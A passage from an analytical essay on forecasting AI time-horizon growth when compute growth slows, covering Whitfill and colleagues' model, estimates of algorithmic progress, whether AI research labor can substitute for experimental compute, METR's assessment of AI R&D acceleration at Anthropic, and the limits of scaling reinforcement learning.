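So a company could postpone part of a slowdown for about two years by shifting compute from experiments to training. Outsiders have had little information about whether this is happening, though Anthropic has started to publish some. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to report three measures, one of which is how it allocates compute. Regular reports of that allocation would let outsiders directly test the premise that the split between experiments and training stays fixed.

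### Compute as the only research input

Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of the second equation because compute may be the main bottleneck, and to keep the result simple. This choice rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without additional chips. They state that their model is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such a singularity begins. In a version with human researchers, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

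AI systems that do research challenge this premise more than human staff do, because their output can grow much faster. The best evidence on them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

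This counts against an explanation that had seemed reasonable earlier in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had suggested that the jump in capability with Claude Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. Progress that stays twice as fast is also hard to reconcile with strict proportionality, because under the formula research compute would have to grow 16-fold a year instead of fourfold.

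But METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the data include models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to whether compute limits research.

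The 80% share for AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it leaves out a likely response by Anthropic. If AI made researchers more productive, they would have more ideas to test, and the company would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

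software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that less than 50% of the acceleration is due to AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because the extra compute could have gone to experiments.

An earlier estimate supports the exponents in this formula. In a July note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guessed that overall R&D would run twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. An exponent of 0.55 on labor gives almost the same result, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.0. Both the estimate and the exponents are informed guesses rather than measurements, but if the exponents are even roughly right, compute is far from the only input. By contrast, the second equation in Whitfill and colleagues' model gives labor an exponent of zero, so making researchers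 3.5 times as productive would not speed up progress.

This premise is probably false if taken literally. Proportionality could still be a good approximation while labor and compute grow together, as they would if companies bought chips to keep up with their AI researchers. But it would overstate the effect of a slowdown in compute growth if AI labor kept growing quickly while the stock of chips stayed nearly fixed.

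### The power law and the Llama and Qwen test

For the years up to 2025, the power law follows from the other premises. If the horizon and effective compute both grew at constant rates, the ratio of those rates, γ, was also constant, so the horizon was proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ. A forecast also requires γ to stay the same at scales no company has reached yet. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the trend over time.

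If horizon follows a power law in training compute, models built with the same methods (fixed A) should fall on a straight line in a plot of log horizon against log training compute. Families built with different methods should fall on parallel lines, because better methods raise the line without changing its slope.

The test used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each comes in several sizes that differ greatly in compute but hardly at all in training methods. Whitfill and colleagues ran METR's tasks only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

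METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains how to infer a model's time horizon from its overall score on a benchmark. Researchers first estimate how long each question takes a person. The overall score alone isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the model's success curve, so they assume that the steepness equals the average on METR's tasks. They then find the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score. The method can produce large errors when a model's horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's typical task.

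This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all of them, but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explains about 91% of the variation within these groups (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). This R² would be 1 if every group followed a perfect straight line with the same slope.

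The lines flatten somewhat at the top, where the largest models have shorter horizons than a straight line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained the Llama versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the same text, so the extra compute went entirely into size. Enlarging a model without giving it more text brings diminishing returns. Frontier companies have probably kept the ratio of text to parameters closer to constant, so their models may not show the same flattening.

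To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The formula estimates a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its number of parameters and the amount of training text. Whitfill and colleagues calculated each model's loss, then the least compute that could have reached the same loss with the best balance of parameters and training text. Using this adjusted compute reduced the flattening and raised the shared-slope R² to 0.949.

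The slope of the adjusted fit is the elasticity, about 0.45. Doubling training compute with methods held fixed lengthens the horizon by about 37%, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.8 times as long. Comparing GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, the two OpenAI models from the previous section, gives nearly the same elasticity. This comparison uses newer models and METR's own measurements, so it gives the estimate some support, but it is a single pair and OpenAI may not have trained both models in the same way.

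Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families and some flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve in which the elasticity falls as compute rises fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Some of the remaining flattening could come from the benchmarks, because inferred horizons are least accurate for models that score much better or much worse than the rest. But if the elasticity does fall as compute rises, the same growth in compute will raise horizons less and less.

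The 30 points also contain less information than 30 separate models would. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes and Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in seven, so the points cover at most ten models, most of them measured several times. The elasticity of 0.45 depends on the assumed steepness of the success curve as well. If the true curves are steeper than assumed, the same difference in scores corresponds to a smaller difference in horizons, and the elasticity is lower.

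The test also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the kind of training that has grown most since 2024. The formula counts a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of training on text prediction. The Chinchilla adjustment can't check this assumption because it relies on loss from the text-prediction phase, which does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both families also date from 2024, before companies scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning. Horizons could respond to reinforcement learning compute with a different elasticity.

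Even a perfect fit would not settle the central dispute over how much improvements in methods depend on growing compute, because the test compares models built with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish their model from others with a constant elasticity. In one such alternative, methods improve by the same percentage every year regardless of compute, and Llama and Qwen would still form parallel straight lines. Nearly half of the slowdown in the worked example depends on the link between compute growth and better methods.

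## Whether better algorithms can make up for slower compute growth

Better algorithms come from experiments and from the people, and increasingly the AI systems, who decide what to test. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows, but if research labor is the bottleneck, it can continue at the old rate. When compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, the horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 if algorithmic progress slows too, but only to 9.5 months if it doesn't.

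Company budgets show how much AI developers value experiments. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Roughly $5 billion went to research and development, and only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. OpenAI probably wouldn't have spent so much on experiments if ideas alone were enough. But it might have spent the same amount even if more researchers could have replaced some of the experiments, as long as chips were cheaper.

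### How fast methods have improved

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a gain of just under threefold a year. This includes only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers do to a model afterward. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models' scores on many benchmarks onto a common scale and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. This estimate includes gains from the later phases because benchmarks test finished models.

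The highest estimates, 16-fold and 60-fold a year, come from a December 2025 analysis of how fast developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analyst identified the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to their compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. The analyst forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

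A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers had made up for weaker methods with a lot of compute, so later models could easily match them with far less. When the analyst removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic accepted that the two models weren't decisive, but still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered.

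A separate problem is that the catch-up figures may overstate progress at the frontier. A follower can train on a larger model's output and knows in advance that the goal is reachable. A company trying to do something no model has done yet has neither advantage, so its progress could be much slower than the catch-up rate of 16-fold a year.

The projected effect of a slowdown depends heavily on which estimate is used. The table covers a scenario in which compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year while methods keep improving at the listed rate.

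| Estimate of yearly algorithmic progress | Share of effective compute growth due to training compute, before the slowdown | Resulting cut in horizon growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (pretraining, 2012–2023) | 56% | 28% |
| 6-fold (benchmark scores) | 44% | 22% |
| 16-fold (catch-up, median) | 33% | 17% |
| 60-fold (catch-up, weighted average) | 25% | 13% |

Even the lower figures are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The article also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data instead of new algorithms.

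Outsiders' estimates of compute are another source of error. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If the overestimates have grown over time, outsiders have credited compute with gains that came from better methods. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. This is more consistent with the estimates of sixfold and above than with the historical threefold.

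Anthropic and OpenAI have both published curves of pretraining loss over time. The curves show the combined effect of compute and methods, and outsiders can't separate the two without knowing how much compute was used for each point.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The table also assumes that a better method is equally useful whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of methods between 2012 and 2023 by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. These experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the published literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

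Much of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained two kinds of network at several sizes: LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, and transformers, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to frontier scale, they could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. For small models, methods had improved far more slowly than the standard estimates implied.

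Algorithmic progress also depends on the size of training runs, apart from any compute needed for experiments. A researcher may need very little compute to invent a method, but the method only becomes valuable once someone trains a large enough model with it. If training runs stopped growing, part of what analysts record as algorithmic progress would disappear, even if researchers had just as many good ideas.

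How much progress analysts attribute to better algorithms depends on how they measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. But if the company had used the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the 2025 methods would have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so the gain without growth in compute would have been 2.5-fold.

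The correction in this example is about a quarter in log terms. Davidson thinks the real effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. The 22,000-fold estimate covers 11 years in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, so it is much more prone to this error than a company's recent figures. Davidson would like companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would show how large the correction is.

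### Adding researchers to the model

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's main formula for horizon growth has no term for research labor, but an appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds one. It replaces experimental compute E in the equation for methods with a combination of experiments and labor L:

E^(1−α) × L^α

The exponent α is labor's share in research. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and it implies that a 1% increase in labor always raises research input by α percent, however much labor there already is. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth of the horizon becomes:

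growth of Y = γ × [(1 + (λ/β)(1−α)) × growth of compute + (λ/β)·α × growth of L]

Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%. They use their own value of 0.454 for γ, the elasticity of horizon to compute with methods held fixed. They take α ≈ 0.67 and λ/β ≈ 0.95 from Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. The ratio λ/β converts growth in research input into growth in methods. They also assume that staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for OpenAI. They don't state the initial rate of compute growth, but if it is fourfold a year, the cut in horizon growth is 43%.

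The cut is nearly half, even though labor has a two-thirds share in research, because staff numbers grow slowly compared with compute. Labor grows 1.6-fold a year, which contributes only 0.30 of the 2.12 annual log growth in effective compute.

AI could change this by making research labor grow much faster. In the last column below, compute growth has halved, but the combined research labor of people and AI systems grows tenfold each year.

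| Log growth rate per year | Compute 4-fold, labor 1.6-fold | Compute 2-fold, labor 1.6-fold | Compute 2-fold, labor 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Methods, from experiments | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Methods, from labor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.47 |
| Effective compute | 2.12 | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Horizon | 0.96 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 8.6 months | 15 months | 7.7 months |

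The extra labor more than offsets the slowdown in compute growth, so the horizon grows slightly faster than before. Labor would need to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon growing at its earlier rate. If compute stopped growing altogether, labor would have to grow 28-fold a year to do the same.

These are rates of growth, so the labor has to keep multiplying. A single tenfold increase in labor would eventually make methods about 4.3 times as efficient and the horizon about 1.9 times as long, equivalent to about eight months of progress at the old pace. The horizon would then return to its previous growth rate, because researchers would have used up the easier ideas sooner. If an AI system made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, it would make up for the horizon growth lost in a little over the first year and a half of the slowdown.

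### AI researchers also need chips

AI would have to supply nearly all of a tenfold yearly increase in research labor, and AI systems run on chips. If the supply of chips only doubles each year, each chip has to produce five times as much research as the year before. Better algorithms would provide some of this increase, because a more efficient model can do the same work with less compute.

A simple assumption is that AI systems do all of the research, and that the amount they do is proportional to the compute they run on multiplied by the efficiency of methods, A. The growth of L is then the growth of compute plus the growth of A. Putting this into the equation for methods and solving for the growth of A gives:

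growth of A = (λ/β) / (1 − α·λ/β) × growth of compute

With Ho and Whitfill's values, methods improve 2.6 times as fast as compute grows, in log terms. If compute doubles each year, methods improve sixfold and research labor grows twelvefold. Tenfold labor growth is therefore not an extreme assumption in this model, and the horizon doubles every 7.3 months.

But if compute grows fourfold a year, the same model gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. Halving compute growth once again halves horizon growth. Full automation of research makes the horizon grow faster at any given rate of compute growth, without making it any less dependent on compute. (The 3.7 months are close to METR's latest measured doubling time of 3.6, but this is probably a coincidence. The fast pace began in 2024, when AI systems did little of the research.)

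This result changes if better methods make AI researchers smarter as well as reducing the compute they need. If each doubling of efficiency roughly tripled the research a chip could produce, the denominator in the formula would fall to zero. Progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, which is the software-only singularity that the compute-only model rules out.

Davidson expresses the same condition as a ratio, r, of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to the growth rate of research inputs. In many models, progress sustains itself when r is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's λ/β of 0.95 equals r when labor and experiments grow together. If only labor grows, r falls to 0.64. Accounting for scale-dependent methods lowers r further, because some of the measured efficiency gain came from larger training runs. These parameters are too uncertain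 to show whether r for AI research is above or below 1.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

The Cobb-Douglas form allows unlimited labor to make up for any shortage of experiments. That is doubtful, because a thousand brilliant researchers who share one chip would soon run out of ideas they could test. A more general formula for research input R has a further parameter, ρ, for how easily labor and experiments replace each other:

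R = [(1−α)·E^ρ + α·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas form. When ρ is negative, labor and experiments are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can add. Typical estimates for capital and labor in manufacturing correspond to a ρ of about −0.4. The next table shows how much research input rises when labor increases and experimental compute stays the same, with α at 0.67.

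| Increase in research labor | ρ near 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 100-fold | 22-fold | 8-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 102-fold | 12-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16-fold | 3.0-fold |

The columns differ by less than a factor of two for a tenfold increase in labor, but by more than a factor of thirty for a thousandfold increase. The first years of automated research would therefore look much the same whether or not a bottleneck came later.

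Complementarity also undoes the offset in the labor model. Suppose ρ is −0.4 and each year compute doubles and labor grows tenfold. The horizon's doubling time starts at 7.7 months, but labor becomes less useful as it outgrows experimental compute. The doubling time rises to 8.6 months after one year, 9.6 after two and 10.8 after three, and it approaches 13.6 months in the long run. By then research progresses only as fast as experimental compute grows, as the compute-only model assumes from the start. On this view, the compute-only model is wrong mainly about the timing, since AI labor would delay the slowdown by several years.

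In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson argued that the bottleneck is weaker than data from manufacturing suggest. Factories' ratios of capital to labor have varied within a narrow range, and nobody knows whether the same ρ applies when labor grows a thousandfold. AI researchers could also turn to ideas they can test with little compute, and each gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips.

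His view has some historical support. The largest training runs have grown about as fast as companies' total compute, so a company today can run hardly more near-frontier experiments than it could years ago, yet methods have kept improving. But the results on scale-dependent methods weaken the case for relying on small experiments. If small experiments understate the value of an idea like the transformer, researchers who can run only small experiments will discard some of the best ideas.

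Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how well labor and compute substitute for each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and fitted two versions of the formula above. When they measured research compute in the ordinary way, they estimated that labor and compute were substitutes. When they measured it by how many near-frontier-size experiments it could run, they estimated that the two were complements. The same data therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on whether important experiments have to be large.

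Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that the debate over a software intelligence explosion needs experiments. A company could, for instance, cut the compute of randomly chosen research teams and measure how much less they achieved. Past data can't replace such a test, because companies have usually hired researchers and bought chips at the same time.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The closest thing to a test of this is the past year at Anthropic, when research labor may have grown much faster than before while the growth of training compute did not speed up as much. METR estimates that the company has progressed roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The published evidence for this estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About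 Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for why the estimate is lower, at 1.4, when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration looks sustained because of the unreleased internal models.

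If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and faster growth in training compute accounts for none of it, then research labor can speed up progress a great deal without training compute growing any faster. The compute-only model does not allow this.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more labor it would take for effective compute to grow twice as fast if training compute grows no faster than before. Methods would have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast, though she uses a range of two to three times to allow for other causes. If labor and experiments are equally important, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, so she puts the increase needed today at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report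 an increase of about twelvefold.

*My picture of the present in AI* gave a far lower estimate earlier. It estimated that AI sped up engineering 1.6-fold but AI progress as a whole only 1.15- to 1.2-fold, because engineering is only part of research labor and labor is only one of the inputs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast. If this skepticism was justified at the time and Cotra is right about November, research labor has grown at a rate comparable to the tenfold growth in the table. But these are informed guesses about somewhat different quantities, and a few months of growth don't show that it can continue for years.

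Even if Cotra's figures are right, they are weak evidence about whether a bottleneck would appear later. A tenfold increase in labor raises research input by a factor of 4.7, 3.6 or 2.5 in the three columns above. If methods improve in proportion to research input, all three are roughly enough for the speed-up she describes. Only complementarity stronger than a ρ of −1 would be hard to reconcile with that speed-up. The difference between the columns would appear after one or two more tenfold increases in labor.

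Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments, which Tadepalli argues it had good reason to do. If so, the past year is not evidence of what happens when labor grows but the amount of experimentation does not. Tadepalli sees this as a reason for regulators to restrict R&D compute if they want to slow AI research.

The speed-up may also have had little to do with AI labor. After METR's report appeared, the forum user nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally did. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore have come from the same reinforcement learning gain a year later.

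METR's horizon data fit this reading fairly well, since the frontier doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 is no shorter than the one METR had measured for models since 2024. Anthropic's account of Mythos also supports this reading. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as saying that it was confident the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this.

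METR accepts part of the argument, in that it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 and attributes only the continuing fast pace mainly to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. So AI's contribution could have become large during 2026 even if it was small when the acceleration began. However, Bot Mutiny notes that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

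Outsiders can't determine whether better algorithms can make up for slower compute growth, because Anthropic redacted the evidence they would need, including estimates of algorithmic progress. The company told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR's overall judgment deserves weight because its staff saw the data, but outsiders can't use the report to estimate α or ρ.

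Statements from people with inside knowledge suggest that better methods have contributed more than larger training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who described gains in compute efficiency as a very large component of the acceleration in AI research. Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has dominated, yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both of his statements can be true if companies have used most of their additional chips to find better methods. In that case, limiting the size of training runs would slow the growth of time horizons much less than limiting the total number of chips a company could use.

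## Whether reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

A company can improve its models without faster growth in compute if it finds a better use for the chips it has. Reinforcement learning (RL) gave AI companies a way to do this in 2024. RL had used so little of their training compute that they could multiply it many times over while the total kept growing about fourfold a year. If that is why time horizons began to grow faster, their growth should slow once RL makes up a large share of training compute, because RL can then grow no faster than the total. Several forecasters expected this to slow progress in 2026 or 2027.

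### How soon the share runs out

Suppose RL takes up 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share then rises by a factor of 10/4, or 2.5, each year, reaching 2.5% after one year, 16% after three, 39% after four and nearly 100% after five. At these growth rates, a starting share s fills the whole budget after ln(1/s) / ln(2.5) years.

The real limit comes somewhat sooner, because a company still has to pretrain its model. If RL stops at half of total compute, it reaches that share in 4.3 years. The 19,000-fold increase in RL compute over that time slows the growth of pretraining compute only slightly, from fourfold to 3.4-fold a year.

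RL compute initially grew much faster than tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, a forecast from 2025, cites a chart in which OpenAI showed about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, and RL compute can't keep growing that fast for long, even if it starts as a small share of training compute.

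| Starting share of RL | Time to fill the budget, growing tenfold a year | Time to fill the budget, growing tenfold every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5 years | 15 months |
| 1% | 5.0 years | 10 months |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 5 months |
| 20% | 1.8 years | 3.5 months |

Epoch AI expected the compute used for RL to catch up with that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. RL compute would then grow only about fourfold a year, and progress might slow. Epoch AI added that companies might run out of suitable training problems before then, but also that progress could continue after compute growth slowed if most of it so far had come from better data and algorithms.

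### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

The few figures from that period are consistent with his view, but they vary widely. Epoch AI put the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute used for pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower share, 3.75%, for its sibling model R1-Zero, based on the 100,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported. The share was less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's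 Phi-4-reasoning. But both models were first trained on reasoning that other companies' models had written, so their figures are weak evidence of how much RL compute it takes to advance the frontier.

By July 2025 at least one company seemed to have reached the limit. When xAI launched Grok 4, it showed a chart in which RL compute was about as large as pretraining compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford judged in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. He estimated that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold, while the total cost of training had at most doubled. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total cost by 5.5.

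The share in 2026 is much less clear. Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, but that figure combines RL with pretraining. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether or when the leading companies reached the point at which RL has to slow down.

### Returns to reinforcement learning compute

How much a slowdown in RL compute matters depends on what the compute buys. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this, mostly on a small model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems the model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

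R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with RL compute C, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

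A ceiling on the pass rate does not necessarily imply a ceiling on the time horizon. Suppose that every test problem takes a person the same time t, that R0 is zero and that A is 1. The odds of success are then (C/C_mid)^B. In METR's success curve they are (h/t)^β, so

h = t × (C/C_mid)^(B/β)

This is a power law, so the horizon grows without limit as compute does. But if A is below 1, the odds cannot exceed A/(1−A), and the horizon levels off too. The best recipe Khatri and colleagues tried on the small model had a ceiling of 0.61. With β at 0.86, that would limit the horizon to about 1.7 times the length of the test problems, however much RL the company added.

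However, some changes to training can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. A larger model outperformed the small one while using a sixth of the RL compute. Companies can therefore get past a ceiling with better methods or a larger pretrained model, but using a larger model would again tie progress in RL to growth in total training compute.

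A ceiling is also hard to predict, so a company may not know it is near one until it has spent the money. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the curve usually flattens only late, at a point most training runs with limited compute don't reach. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning, which are closer to METR's tasks.

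### Ord's argument and the replies to it

Ord argues that RL scales so poorly that its main contribution may already be over. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 roughly confirms this, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

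Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step by letting a model think longer takes 1,000 times as much inference compute, and matching it through RL takes a millionfold increase in RL compute, which is twice as many orders of magnitude. The first millionfold increase was cheap because companies started with almost no RL compute. A second is out of reach, although Ord allowed that increases of 10 or 100 times could bring another jump or two in reasoning.

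He also argues that much of the gain from RL came from longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored somewhat higher than Sonnet 3.6 with answers of the same length, but the larger improvement came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use of the model, while RL is a one-time cost.

Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. In his view, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. He suspected that most progress in 2025 did not come from inference scaling, except for some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His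 charts used invented data, so the reply clarified what to measure but did not establish how much of the progress came from inference scaling.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better training methods also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe, for example, improved more than twice as steeply with compute as the method DeepSeek had used, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was still a small part of the cost.

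Ord's conclusion depends heavily on the slope. If the slope doubled, RL would be as efficient as inference on his measure, and his millionfold increase would shrink to a thousandfold. At fourfold growth a year, that would still take five years, compared with ten for a millionfold increase.

Part of the poor slope may come from answers getting longer during training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Companies could reduce this effect by controlling answer length.

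A comparison on AIME may also understate how much RL lengthens time horizons. Epoch AI points out that RL has allowed models to do many of METR's tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. RL's benefit on those tasks therefore can't be converted into an equivalent amount of inference compute. Ord's argument is good evidence that RL compute became expensive, but much weaker evidence that growth in time horizons had to slow.

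### A model with two components

Another argument for a slowdown needs no estimate of RL compute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat a model's horizon as the product of a base ability and a reasoning ability:

h = c₁ × b(d) × (1 + c₂ × r(d))

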